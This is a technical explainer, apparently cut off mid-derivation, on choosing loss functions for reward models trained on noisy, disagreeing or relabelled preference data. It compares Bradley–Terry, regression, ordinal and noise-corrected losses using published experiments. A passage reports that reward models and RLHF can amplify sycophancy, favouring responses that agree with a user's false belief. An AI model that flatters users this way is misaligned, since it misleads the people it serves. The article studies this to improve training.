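# Loss functions for training reward models on noisy or repeatedly refreshed preference labels

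## Reward models, preference labels and the ways labels go wrong

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for a better response. Developers use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that has already undergone supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect preference labels, each recording which of two responses to a prompt someone judged better, and fit a reward model to them. They then train the language model, now called the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

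Preference labels are often wrong. Raters make mistakes, disagree or reward the wrong thing, and in many pipelines the labels come from a model and change as training goes on. A developer has to choose a loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, with these faults in mind.

### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters, so a response that scores 2.1 is selected whether the next best scores 2.0 or −5.

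Training a policy also draws on the size of the differences. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response and $r$ the score. The second term penalises the policy $\pi$ for moving away from its starting point $\pi_{\text{base}}$; KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. In the ideal case the solution has a closed form, $\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$. A response that scores one point above another therefore gains a factor of $e^{\beta}$ on it, and a reward model that ranks correctly but exaggerates its differences will produce a different policy.

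### The Bradley–Terry loss

Comparisons contain no scores, so something has to connect the two. The standard link is a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write the reward gap between two responses as $\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$, and let $P$ be the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$. The assumption is that the gap equals the log-odds of preference:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \Delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} = \sigma(\Delta).$$

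The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, also called the sigmoid. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

Fitting the scores is then ordinary maximum likelihood. For a recorded comparison with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the model gives the record a probability of $\sigma(\Delta)$, with $\Delta = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$. Taking the negative logarithm gives the Bradley–Terry loss,

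$$L = -\log\sigma(\Delta) = \log(1+e^{-\Delta}),$$

which training averages over the dataset. Both forms turn up in published work, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that they are the same.

The gradient shows what each label does to the network. Since $dL/d\Delta = -(1-\sigma(\Delta)) = -\sigma(-\Delta)$, the gradient in the network's parameters $\theta$ is

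$$\nabla_\theta L = -\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta r(x,y_c) - \nabla_\theta r(x,y_r)\big].$$

A training step raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one, with a weight equal to the probability the model currently assigns to the opposite label. The weight is about 0.05 when the model agrees with the label by a score gap of 3, and about 0.95 when it disagrees by the same gap. This is sensible if the labels are right, but it gives a reversed label on an easy pair about twenty times the weight of a correct label on a similar pair.

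Adding a constant $c(x)$ to every score for one prompt leaves the probabilities, the loss and the gradient unchanged, because the constant cancels in $\Delta$. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistical theory, treats this as a failure of identifiability, meaning that the data cannot determine the scores without an extra constraint. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore cannot show which response is better. In principle, this affects neither use of the scores. Best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, and in the closed-form policy above, the factor $e^{\beta c(x)}$ is the same for every response and cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

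*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of sufficient conditions for the log-odds assumption. Every response has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the larger total, and the differences between those biases follow a logistic distribution. (If the differences are Gaussian, the result is Thurstone's older model, which uses the cumulative normal curve instead of the sigmoid.) Giving each response one score also assumes that all responses fall into a single order, as *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out. No set of scores can fit a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

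Preference data are also very sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot arena that compared 130 models 1.7 million times. In a typical reward-model dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses yield $N/2$ comparisons. The network cannot estimate each response's score separately and has to infer it from features that responses share. Label errors that correlate with such a feature therefore do more harm than random errors.

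### Hard labels, soft labels and two kinds of loss

A hard label is 0 or 1. A soft label is a probability between them: if three of four annotators prefer the first response, the label $q$ can be 0.75. The Bradley–Terry loss extends to soft labels as a cross-entropy, the loss that scores a predicted distribution against a target distribution:

$$L = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p), \qquad p = \sigma(\Delta).$$

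Setting $q=1$ gives the loss above. The derivative with respect to the gap is $p - q$, so the loss is lowest where the prediction equals the label. For $q = 0.75$, that is at a gap of $\log 3$, or about 1.1. For a hard label, the loss has no minimum at any finite gap, and Tang and colleagues note that the logistic loss keeps pushing predictions towards infinity when the data allow a perfect split.

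Mean squared error (MSE), the usual regression loss, is the average squared difference between predicted and target numbers: $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\hat{y}_i - t_i)^2$. It suits labels that are numbers to begin with, such as helpfulness ratings from 1 to 5. When the same input has many conflicting labels, both MSE and cross-entropy are lowest when the model predicts the average label. For example, if 70 of 100 judges pick the first response, cross-entropy on their hard labels is lowest at $p = 0.7$. More labels therefore bring the model closer to the average label, and whether that helps depends on what the average label is.

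### Random flips

Suppose that every recorded preference has the same probability $\varepsilon$, the flip rate, of being the reverse of the true one. A pair with true preference probability $p$ then shows up in the data with probability

$$\tilde{p} = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p.$$

As long as the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $\tilde{p}$ rises with $p$ and crosses 0.5 at the same point. With enough data, the fitted model therefore still ranks responses correctly, but its probabilities are too close to 0.5. At a flip rate of 20%, a true 90% preference becomes 74%, and the fitted reward gap shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.05. More data doesn't fix this, but a corrected loss can if the developer knows the flip rate.

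Experiments agree about the order. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) randomised a growing share of the training labels and measured reward-model accuracy against clean ones. On one benchmark average accuracy went from 0.804 with a quarter of the labels randomised to 0.757 with half and 0.722 with three quarters, then dropped to 0.532, about chance, when all were random. On a second, harder benchmark the slope was similar, from 0.655 down to 0.597 and then 0.452. (A randomised label is sometimes right by luck, so these shares overstate the flip rate.)

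Experimenters use a uniform flip rate for convenience. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for example, tests its methods by reversing 20% or 40% of the labels in public datasets. Human errors are probably more common when the two responses are similar in quality, and Sun and colleagues build this into their theory by letting the chance of a correct label rise with the true difference in utility. Such errors do little harm to the ranking, because the two responses are almost equally good, but they are almost impossible to find afterwards. In simulations, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) detected nearly all clear-cut flips, but it reports that no method could undo flips between responses of similar quality.

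### Real disagreement

Two annotators can give opposite labels without either making a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual annotations behind two public datasets, MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Annotators diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The researchers read samples of the diverging cases and found that more than 75% involved matters such as verbosity, complexity or a prompt open to several readings. Outright errors in a response played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

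Collecting more labels does not remove real disagreement among annotators. If 60% of people prefer the shorter answer, a thousand votes give a more precise estimate of 60%. Taking the majority vote treats the minority as noise. It turns 0.6 into 1, which trains the reward model to treat the preference as certain when people are divided. Zhang and colleagues trained a regression reward model on aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings and found an average predicted reward gap of 1.57 points between the two responses on pairs where annotators agreed. The gap was only slightly smaller, at 1.34, on pairs where different annotators significantly preferred opposite responses. They report that Bradley–Terry models have the same problem even when trained on every annotator's label, so keeping the individual votes is not enough. Because each pair has so few votes, the model also has to learn which kinds of pairs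 divide people.

### Errors that follow the response

The most damaging errors depend on something in the response itself: its length, its formatting, its willingness to agree with the user. Let $u(y)$ be the true quality of a response and $f(y)$ some irrelevant feature, and suppose that raters give the feature a weight $b$. Their log-odds of preferring $y_1$ are then

$$\big[u(y_1) + b f(y_1)\big] - \big[u(y_2) + b f(y_2)\big].$$

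These labels satisfy the Bradley–Terry assumption exactly, but with the wrong score. With unlimited data, the fitted reward is $u + bf$ plus a constant. More data does not average out the bias, because it has the same direction in every label. A held-out test set from the same raters will not reveal it either, because those labels share the bias. A model that labels with perfect consistency can also be wrong in this way. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a teacher model whose reward is the true reward plus a component in an unrelated direction, and uses it to produce pseudo-labels (labels generated by a model).

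*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from Skywork, a preference collection behind many open reward models. When only one of the two responses used list-style formatting, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time. The study also tested trained reward models by exaggerating one feature of a response while holding the rest steady, then comparing the models' choices with people's judgements of the same pairs. Averaged over five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness. The skew toward lists in the labels is a reason to look for bias but does not establish it. Models and people agreed more on lists than on any other feature, so the skew may largely reflect a real preference for them.

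Training a policy can then amplify the error. Shapira and colleagues prove that optimisation increases an unwanted behaviour whenever that behaviour is associated with high reward among the starting policy's responses, and that bias in the raters' preferences can produce this association even with infinite data. For questions in which the user states a false belief, they had public reward models score 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. As N grew, best-of-N selection increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

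Some labelling errors are partly random and partly systematic. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress during annotation may shift what raters reward. The paper offers a hypothesis and an audit plan but no measurements yet. Its statistical point holds even if the hypothesis is wrong. Shifts that are independent and centred on a stable preference behave like random noise and average out with more labels, but a persistent shift in one direction does not. Correlation between raters' errors also reduces how much information the labels carry. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand judgements of one pair of responses carry about as much information as ten independent ones.

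### Fixed and moving targets

The discussion so far has assumed that labels stay fixed. A training target is stationary if it does not change while the model is fitting it. The set of training pairs and the label on a given pair can each change separately.

With a fixed human dataset, neither changes. Tang and colleagues call such data offline, meaning that it was collected without interacting with the model being trained. Fixed labels can still be wrong, and a large network can eventually memorise a wrong label that it sees on every pass through the data. For this reason, the usual practice, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to train a reward model for only one pass.

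In the second case, the pairs stay the same and the model rewrites their labels. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) does this after every epoch (one pass through the data), replacing each label with a weighted mix of its old value and the model's current prediction. For example, with a label of 1, a prediction of 0.6 and a weight of 0.3 on the prediction, the refreshed label is 0.88. If the prediction stays at 0.6, the next label is about 0.80. The target is partly bootstrapped, meaning computed from the model's own earlier output. This can weaken wrong labels, but also correct ones that the model has not yet learned.

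In the third case, the policy changes and the developer collects new comparisons of its responses. This changes the set of pairs, but recorded labels stay fixed, and the correct label for an old pair stays the same unless the judges' standards drift. Lambert and Calandra (2023) observe in *The Alignment Ceiling* that a reward model learns from a closed distribution of preference data that does not match what users send. A policy under training adds to the mismatch by writing responses unlike those in the original set.

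Much of the evidence on moving targets comes from value functions in reinforcement learning and does not automatically apply to reward models. A value function predicts how much reward is still to come from a given point in a response. Its targets usually come from responses newly sampled from the current policy, so a change in the policy changes both the inputs and the correct target for a given input. In reward model training, collecting new comparisons changes the inputs, while relabelling each epoch changes the targets for the same inputs.

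### Three standards for a loss

A loss can do well by one standard and badly by another. The most lenient standard asks only that the reward model rank responses in the same order as the true reward. Sun and colleagues argue that this is enough, and that also requiring accurate probabilities may make the problem harder than necessary. Correct ranking is enough for best-of-N, but not for policy training with a KL penalty. There the policy depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, through $e^{\beta r}$, so stretching some gaps more than others changes the policy even when the ranking stays the same.

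A reward model is calibrated if the responses it predicts will win 70% of the time do win 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. This is a stricter requirement than ranking responses correctly, and randomly flipped labels can ruin calibration even when they leave the ranking intact.

The remaining standard is stable training, which means that scores stay finite and updates do not change sharply when a label is wrong or has just changed. With cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to the gap is $p - q$, which never exceeds 1 in size, while the derivative of a squared error grows in proportion to the error. This favours cross-entropy when targets jump, but it does not stop scores from drifting slowly under hard labels. A network that has memorised a fixed set of majority votes can rank every training pair as the majority did while its gaps keep growing and its predictions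 approach certainty on pairs where people split 60 to 40.

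## Choosing between a pairwise classification loss and a regression loss

With a fixed dataset, losses differ in the target the model has to match and in how strongly training adjusts the scores when the model misses it. The Bradley–Terry loss is a pairwise classification loss because its target is which of two responses won. A regression loss has a numerical target. Developers use at least three different numbers as targets, and a wrong label affects each one differently.

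### What a regression loss can aim at

The simplest regression target is an absolute rating. An annotator gives a response a score $t$, say from 0 to 4, and the loss is $(r(x,y)-t)^2$. Responses need not be paired. Ratings also determine the constant $c(x)$ that comparisons leave undetermined, so a 4 means roughly the same thing on different prompts, provided annotators use the scale consistently.

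A developer can instead regress the reward gap $\Delta$ onto a target $t$, with the loss $(\Delta - t)^2$. The target may be the difference between two ratings. With plain comparisons, it can be a fixed number, such as 1 in favour of the response the annotator chose.

One can also keep the Bradley–Terry probability but replace the log loss with the squared error $(\sigma(\Delta)-q)^2$, where $q$ is 1 for a hard label. Forecasters call this loss the Brier score.

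Suppose 80% of the labels comparing responses A and B favour A. The Bradley–Terry loss and squared error on the probability are both lowest at a predicted probability of 0.8, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4. Squared error on the reward gap, with targets of +1 and −1, also favours A but is lowest at a gap of 0.6, the average target ($0.8 - 0.2$).

The gap loss has a convenient property under random flips. If $p$ is the true preference probability and $\varepsilon$ the flip rate, the best gap is

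$$2\tilde p - 1 = (1-2\varepsilon)(2p-1),$$

so uniform flips shrink every gap by the same factor, and a different KL penalty can compensate. Bradley–Terry gaps shrink unevenly. At a flip rate of 20%, the gap for a true 60% preference keeps about 60% of its size, while the gap for a true 99% preference keeps only 29%. The drawback of the ±1 targets is that they do not add up. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the two best gaps are 0.8 each, which puts A ahead of C by 1.6, although no average of +1s and −1s can exceed 1. Under Bradley–Terry the same two preferences imply that A beats C about 99% of the time, and nothing conflicts.

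### One wrong label

Take a pair on which the model is right and the annotator is wrong. The model scores the better response 4 points above the worse one, but the dataset records the worse one as the winner. Measured from the recorded winner to the recorded loser, the reward gap is −4, and $\sigma(-4)$ is about 0.018. The gradients with respect to the gap have these sizes:

- logistic (Bradley–Terry) loss: $1-\sigma(\Delta) = 0.98$
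- squared error on the gap with target 1: $2\,|\Delta-1| = 10$
- squared error on the probability: $2\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))^2\,\sigma(\Delta) \approx 0.035$

These sizes are hard to compare directly because the learning rate and the optimiser rescale them. A more useful comparison is between a mislabelled pair and other pairs under the same loss. The table gives the push towards the recorded winner at several gaps.

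| Reward gap in the recorded direction | Logistic loss | Squared error on the gap, target 1 | Squared error on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 1.00 | 18 | 0.0007 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 10 | 0.035 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −6 | 0.0006 |

Under the logistic loss, the wrong label at a gap of −4 produces a gradient about twice as large as that of a pair on which the model is undecided, and a worse outlier at −8 produces one hardly any larger. Under squared error on the gap, the gradient is five times that of an undecided pair at −4 and nine times at −8, so a few labels that contradict confident predictions can dominate a batch. Squared error also penalises correctly labelled pairs whose gap exceeds the target. At a gap of 4, for example, it produces a gradient of magnitude 6 that pushes the gap back down.

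Squared error on the probability gives the outlier a gradient of only 0.035, about one seventh of the gradient for a pair with equal scores. The gradient is largest at a gap of about −0.7 and shrinks on both sides. This limits the damage that bad labels do to a good model, but the gradient is just as small when the label is right and the model is confidently wrong, so the model may never recover. The loss therefore works better for a model that already ranks most pairs correctly than for one at the start of training.

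With absolute ratings, the size of a labeling error depends on the scale. Under squared error, if the model predicts 4 for a response that deserves a 4, recording a 0 gives a gradient of 8, while an error of one point gives a gradient of 2. Averaging ratings from several annotators makes the extreme case rarer.

### A matched comparison at 70 billion parameters

A fair test of the losses needs ratings and preferences for the same responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both. Annotators rated each response in a pair on helpfulness and four other attributes, then chose the better one and marked it slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses but could not declare a tie. For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar votes. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three votes were still far apart and the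 22% whose average rounded to zero, which left 6,766 pairs for training.

The preference strength $m$, from 1 to 3, allows two variants of the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

The margin variant, from Meta's Llama 2 project, keeps the gradient large until the gap is well above $m$. For a pair labeled "much better" that the model already ranks correctly by 1 point, the gradient's magnitude is 0.88, against 0.27 under the plain loss. The scaled variant, which Wang and colleagues introduced, multiplies the plain loss's gradient by $m$, as if the pair appeared $m$ times in the data.

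They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each loss and tested the models on RewardBench, a public set of 2,985 comparisons. The score is the average accuracy over four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Regression on helpfulness alone scored 93.0, and regression on all five attributes scored 92.4. The Bradley–Terry variants, which started from either the language model or the finished helpfulness regression model, scored as follows:

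| Loss | From the language model | From the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between regression and Bradley–Terry matters little as long as the loss uses the strength of each preference. The 0.3-point difference between helpfulness regression and the scaled loss is too small to show which is better. When they retrained their 93.7 model without 42 prompts that overlapped with RewardBench, it scored 93.3. They also used RewardBench to choose which of several saved checkpoints to report.

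The combined model's advantage seems to come from its separately collected preference labels. When the researchers instead converted the helpfulness ratings into pairs for the second stage, the score was 92.9, no better than regression alone. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so the preference labels contain information that the ratings lack.

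Reversing the two stages, so that regression started from the scaled Bradley–Terry model, reached only 92.2, below regression from scratch. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed range, and this model's scores ran from about −35 to 5, while the ratings ran from 0 to 4. A prediction of −35 for a response rated 4 gives a squared-error gradient of magnitude 78. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result to the very large initial losses.

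Label cleaning had about as much effect as the choice of loss. Restoring the 10% of pairs with widely spread votes lowered the best model's score from 93.7 to 92.7, and averaging all the votes instead of the three most similar lowered it to 92.3. By comparison, the four single-stage runs that used helpfulness ratings or preferences spanned 1.5 points. The researchers also argue that the scaled loss should resist annotation errors, because errors are more common among slight preferences, which get the least weight. This is plausible, but they did not test it by adding errors. It also depends on where the errors fall, because the same weighting triples the effect of a reversed label marked "much better".

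### Why smaller models showed a much larger difference

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) repeated the comparison on 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, using the same ratings, preferences and benchmark. Regression scored higher with 37 of the models, and its average lead across all 40 was 13 points. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, regression scored 83.2 and Bradley–Terry scored 68.7.

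The amount of information in the labels may be part of the explanation. The Bradley–Terry models were trained for one pass on fewer than 7,000 pairs, each with one binary label. The regression models were trained for two passes on about 100,000 graded ratings, five for each response. Their data also included the near-tied pairs that the preference set leaves out. Ahrabian and colleagues then combined the five predicted attributes into one score by searching for the weights that ranked the most validation preferences correctly, so the regression models also made some use of comparisons.

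But the plain Bradley–Terry model with 70 billion parameters also trained once on binary labels without ties, and it scored only 1.5 points below helpfulness regression. The loss of ties and preference strengths cannot explain the 13-point gap unless smaller models depend on that information far more. Extra attributes are not an obvious advantage either, since regression on helpfulness alone did slightly better than regression on all five attributes in the larger study.

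The remaining factors are model size and the training itself. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two losses shrinks as models get stronger and might vanish at 70 billion parameters. Their results only weakly support this. The two strong models they cite, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and gemma-2-9b-it, show differences of 10 and 16 points. Falcon3-10B-Instruct, the biggest model in the study and the third best under regression, shows the largest difference, 28 points.

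Some of the Bradley–Terry runs look like failed training. In chat, the easiest category, Falcon3-10B-Instruct scored 53.1% with Bradley–Terry, barely above guessing, and 95.5% with regression. The regression score shows that the model has the knowledge needed to separate those responses, so the Bradley–Terry run must have failed to bring it out. Ahrabian and colleagues also report much more overfitting and instability with Bradley–Terry. Results from *Beyond Binary Preferences* also suggest this. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the margin loss on HelpSteer2 preferences scored 80.2 on RewardBench, far above 68.7, although its training did use the preference strengths.

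The study is therefore good evidence that plain Bradley–Terry training is fragile with a small model and a few thousand pairs, but weaker evidence that squared error is the better objective. One plausible reason is that with a hard preference label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, while a rating gives each response a definite target. The number of passes matters too. At 70 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues found that more than one pass with Bradley–Terry led to overfitting and a drastically higher validation loss, while they trained their regression models for two.

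### If only the ranking matters

RewardBench counts correctly ranked pairs. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, which they call order consistency. If they are right, a developer doesn't need either of these losses. Any method works if it predicts the order of pairs and supplies a continuous score that reproduces that order.

Their alternative to Bradley–Terry is a plain classifier that looks at one response at a time. Each response gets the label 1 if it won its comparison and 0 if it lost, and the classifier's log-odds serve as the reward. If $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss on a pair is

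$$\log(1+e^{-s_c}) + \log(1+e^{s_r}).$$

Multiplying the two brackets gives $1 + e^{-(s_c-s_r)}$ plus two positive terms. The classifier's loss is therefore always larger than the Bradley–Terry loss for the same scores, and driving it towards zero also drives the Bradley–Terry loss towards zero. In practice, the classification loss is attractive because it works with any off-the-shelf classifier, including decision trees, which are hard to train with a loss on score differences.

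The classifier estimates how likely a response is to win against a typical opponent. For a given prompt, that probability rises with the response's quality as long as all responses face similar opponents. If a developer pairs strong models' outputs with each other and weak models' outputs with each other, a good response that narrowly loses gets the same label of 0 as a bad response that loses, and the classifier can rank responses in the wrong order.

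Sun and colleagues tested the idea with labels from an existing reward model, whose scores they treated as the true rewards. They introduced errors more often on close pairs and varied the overall share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%, with 40,000 comparisons in each training set. They then used each trained model to pick the best of 500 responses and measured how much the existing model's score improved. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. As errors increased, the classifiers' performance fell less, and they overtook Bradley–Terry. In a separate test with 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, the classifiers did better at every size.

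The theory behind the method does not explain this robustness. Its guarantee assumes that the learned model agrees with more than 85% of the recorded labels in the population. When 38% of those labels are wrong, a model that orders every pair correctly agrees with only 62% of them. At high error rates, support for the method therefore comes from the experiments, which were narrow. The reward models were small networks or trees on top of fixed text embeddings, the errors were unrelated to features such as length, and best-of-500 selection depends only on the ranking. The experiments did not test policy training, where the size of the gaps between rewards also matters.

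Binary labels provide little information about the size of the reward gap between two responses. In the analysis by Sun and colleagues, a small error in the estimated preference probability $p$ produces an error in the gap that is $1/(p(1-p))$ times as large. This factor is 4 for an evenly matched pair and about 57 at a gap of 4. When one response is clearly better, more binary comparisons therefore add little information about how much better it is, while graded labels supply that information.

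### Ordinal losses for graded preferences

Margin and scaled losses use graded labels, but someone has to decide that "much better" is worth exactly 3. *Beyond Binary Preferences* learns this from the data with ordinal regression, an established statistical method for ordered categories. The model places thresholds $\zeta_k$ along the line of possible reward gaps, so that each strength of preference occupies an interval. The probability of the label "level $k$ in favour of the first response" is

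$$P(k) = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-\Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_k-\Delta),$$

and the loss is $-\log P(k)$. Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model together. Near-ties get an interval of their own around zero, so a developer does not have to throw them away.

The gradient shows how this loss relates to the others. Differentiating with respect to the gap gives

$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta} = 1 - \sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-\Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_k-\Delta),$$

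which always lies between −1 and 1 and is zero halfway between the two thresholds. Suppose "slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5. A wrong label at a gap of −4 then produces a push of 0.98, as with Bradley–Terry. At a gap of +4, where squared error on the gap pulls back with a force of 6, the ordinal loss pulls back with 0.9. It combines a finite target with a bounded response to outliers.

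For the strongest label, the interval has no upper end, so the gap can again grow without limit. The paper proves that if the model places every training pair in its correct interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. Penalizing the squared size of the thresholds remedies this.

The researchers compared the ordinal loss with the margin and scaled variants, and with soft labels that assign a fixed probability to each preference strength. They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets and tested each on two benchmarks. With thresholds placed symmetrically around zero, the ordinal loss had the best average in 7 of the 12 combinations and tied for last in one. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in 7 of the 12, which hardly supports a general preference for either. All models trained for eight passes over the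 data, which may have hurt the older losses, given how quickly Bradley–Terry overfitted at 70 billion parameters.

On test pairs, the jointly trained model predicted the strength of preference to within one level 72.5% of the time. The best result from fitting thresholds afterwards to models trained with the older losses was 48.7%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also reports that the ordinal loss cut the average score gap on wrongly ranked pairs to 0.5, from 3.8 with plain Bradley–Terry. Some of this drop may reflect a difference in scale, because the penalty on the thresholds limits the scale of the scores, while eight passes of Bradley–Terry training inflate it. Whether an error of 0.5 is small depends on the model's usual gaps.

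When the researchers shifted labels by one level, as an overly cautious or overly generous annotator might, accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 0.81 and 0.85 even with every label altered, compared with 0.843 on clean data. The thresholds can move to compensate for a consistent change in how people use the scale. Replacing labels at random reduced accuracy more, as reported earlier. These results are for the ordinal loss alone, so they do not establish that it withstands noise better than Bradley–Terry.

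The number of label levels should also matter for process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. With two levels, such as right and wrong, squared error and cross-entropy have the same best prediction, so the choice should make little difference. With three, ordinary cross-entropy ignores the order of the levels, while squared error penalizes a two-level miss more than a one-level miss, which may give regression an advantage. None of the experiments above tested this. Step labels are judgements of single items, so the argument applies more to rating regression than to pairwise losses.

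### Conditions that favour each loss

Regression on absolute ratings is the safer choice when several annotators have rated each response and the base model has fewer than about 10 billion parameters. It also suits developers who need a cut-off, for example to keep only training examples rated above 3. Developers cannot set such a cut-off on Bradley–Terry scores. Wang and colleagues' final model gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response at −15 was as likely to be the preferred response as the rejected one.

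If the data contain only winners and losers, Bradley–Terry is the natural starting point, trained for a single pass while validation loss is monitored closely. The plain classifier is worth trying when more than about 10% of the labels are wrong and the reward model will only select among finished responses. For graded preferences, the scaled loss is an easy baseline because it adds only one multiplication. The ordinal loss is worth its extra parameters when annotators use the scale differently or when the size of the reward gaps will influence a policy. A developer with both ratings and separately collected preferences can train on the ratings first, then the preferences.

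Squared error on the gap makes sense only when the target is a reliable number, such as the difference between two averaged ratings. With a fixed target of 1 and unreliable labels, it gives the most influence to the labels most likely to be wrong. Squared error on the probability gives those labels little influence, and is best used late in training, when a confident disagreement is more likely to come from a wrong label than from a model error. This advice is based on the gradients of the two losses, since none of the benchmark comparisons above included either one. Developers who want numerical targets without large gradients can also divide the rating scale into bins and train with cross-entropy, as HL-Gauss does.

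## Adjusting the loss for wrong labels

A developer who knows that some labels are wrong can adjust the loss to account for them. In the earlier pair, the true preference probability is 0.9, and suppose annotators reverse 20% of the labels at random. The better response then wins 74 of every 100 recorded comparisons. Of the 26 it loses, 18 are reversed labels and 8 are correctly recorded minority preferences. Two of the 74 wins are also reversed labels.

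The Bradley–Terry loss therefore learns a reward gap of 1.05 instead of the correct 2.20. Temperature scaling cannot correct this for all pairs because it multiplies every gap by the same constant, while flips shrink large gaps by a larger factor than small ones.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces a hard label of 1 with $1-s$ and a hard label of 0 with $s$. Write $\ell(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$ for the Bradley–Terry loss, with the gap measured from the recorded winner to the recorded loser. Since $\ell(-\Delta) = \ell(\Delta) + \Delta$, the smoothed loss is

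$$(1-s)\,\ell(\Delta) + s\,\ell(-\Delta) = \ell(\Delta) + s\Delta,$$

which is the plain loss plus a charge on the size of the gap. With $s = 0.2$, the average target for the example pair is $0.8 \times 0.74 + 0.2 \times 0.26 = 0.644$, and the best gap falls to 0.59. Smoothing at the true flip rate has the same effect on the average label as flipping the labels a second time.

Label smoothing can still help, because it stops reward gaps from growing without limit when a large network fits each hard label separately. With smoothing strength $s$, the loss on a single label is lowest at a gap of $\log\frac{1-s}{s}$, which is 2.94 for $s=0.05$, 2.20 for $s=0.1$ and 1.39 for $s=0.2$. The smoothing strength therefore limits the model's confidence, and a developer has no reason to set it equal to the flip rate.

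Tuning $s$ is difficult because the held-out labels usually contain the same flips. The log loss on those labels is lowest for a model that predicts 74% on the example pair, so the developer cannot use it to detect the shrinkage. Accuracy is more useful. A model that agrees with a share $a$ of the clean labels will agree with a share $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)a$ of the noisy labels. At a flip rate of 20%, clean accuracies of 75% and 80% become 65% and 68%. The better model still scores higher, but the developer needs a larger test set to detect the smaller gap.

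### The unbiased loss

Instead of adding a charge on the gap, one can look for a loss whose average over random flips equals the clean loss. Try a combination $\hat\ell(\Delta) = a\,\ell(\Delta) + b\,\ell(-\Delta)$, and let $\Delta$ be the gap in the direction of the label before any flip. Averaging over the flip gives

$$(1-\varepsilon)\hat\ell(\Delta) + \varepsilon\hat\ell(-\Delta) = \big[(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon b\big]\ell(\Delta) + \big[(1-\varepsilon)b + \varepsilon a\big]\ell(-\Delta).$$

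The first bracket has to equal 1 and the second 0. Solving the two equations gives $a = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$ and $b = -\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$, so

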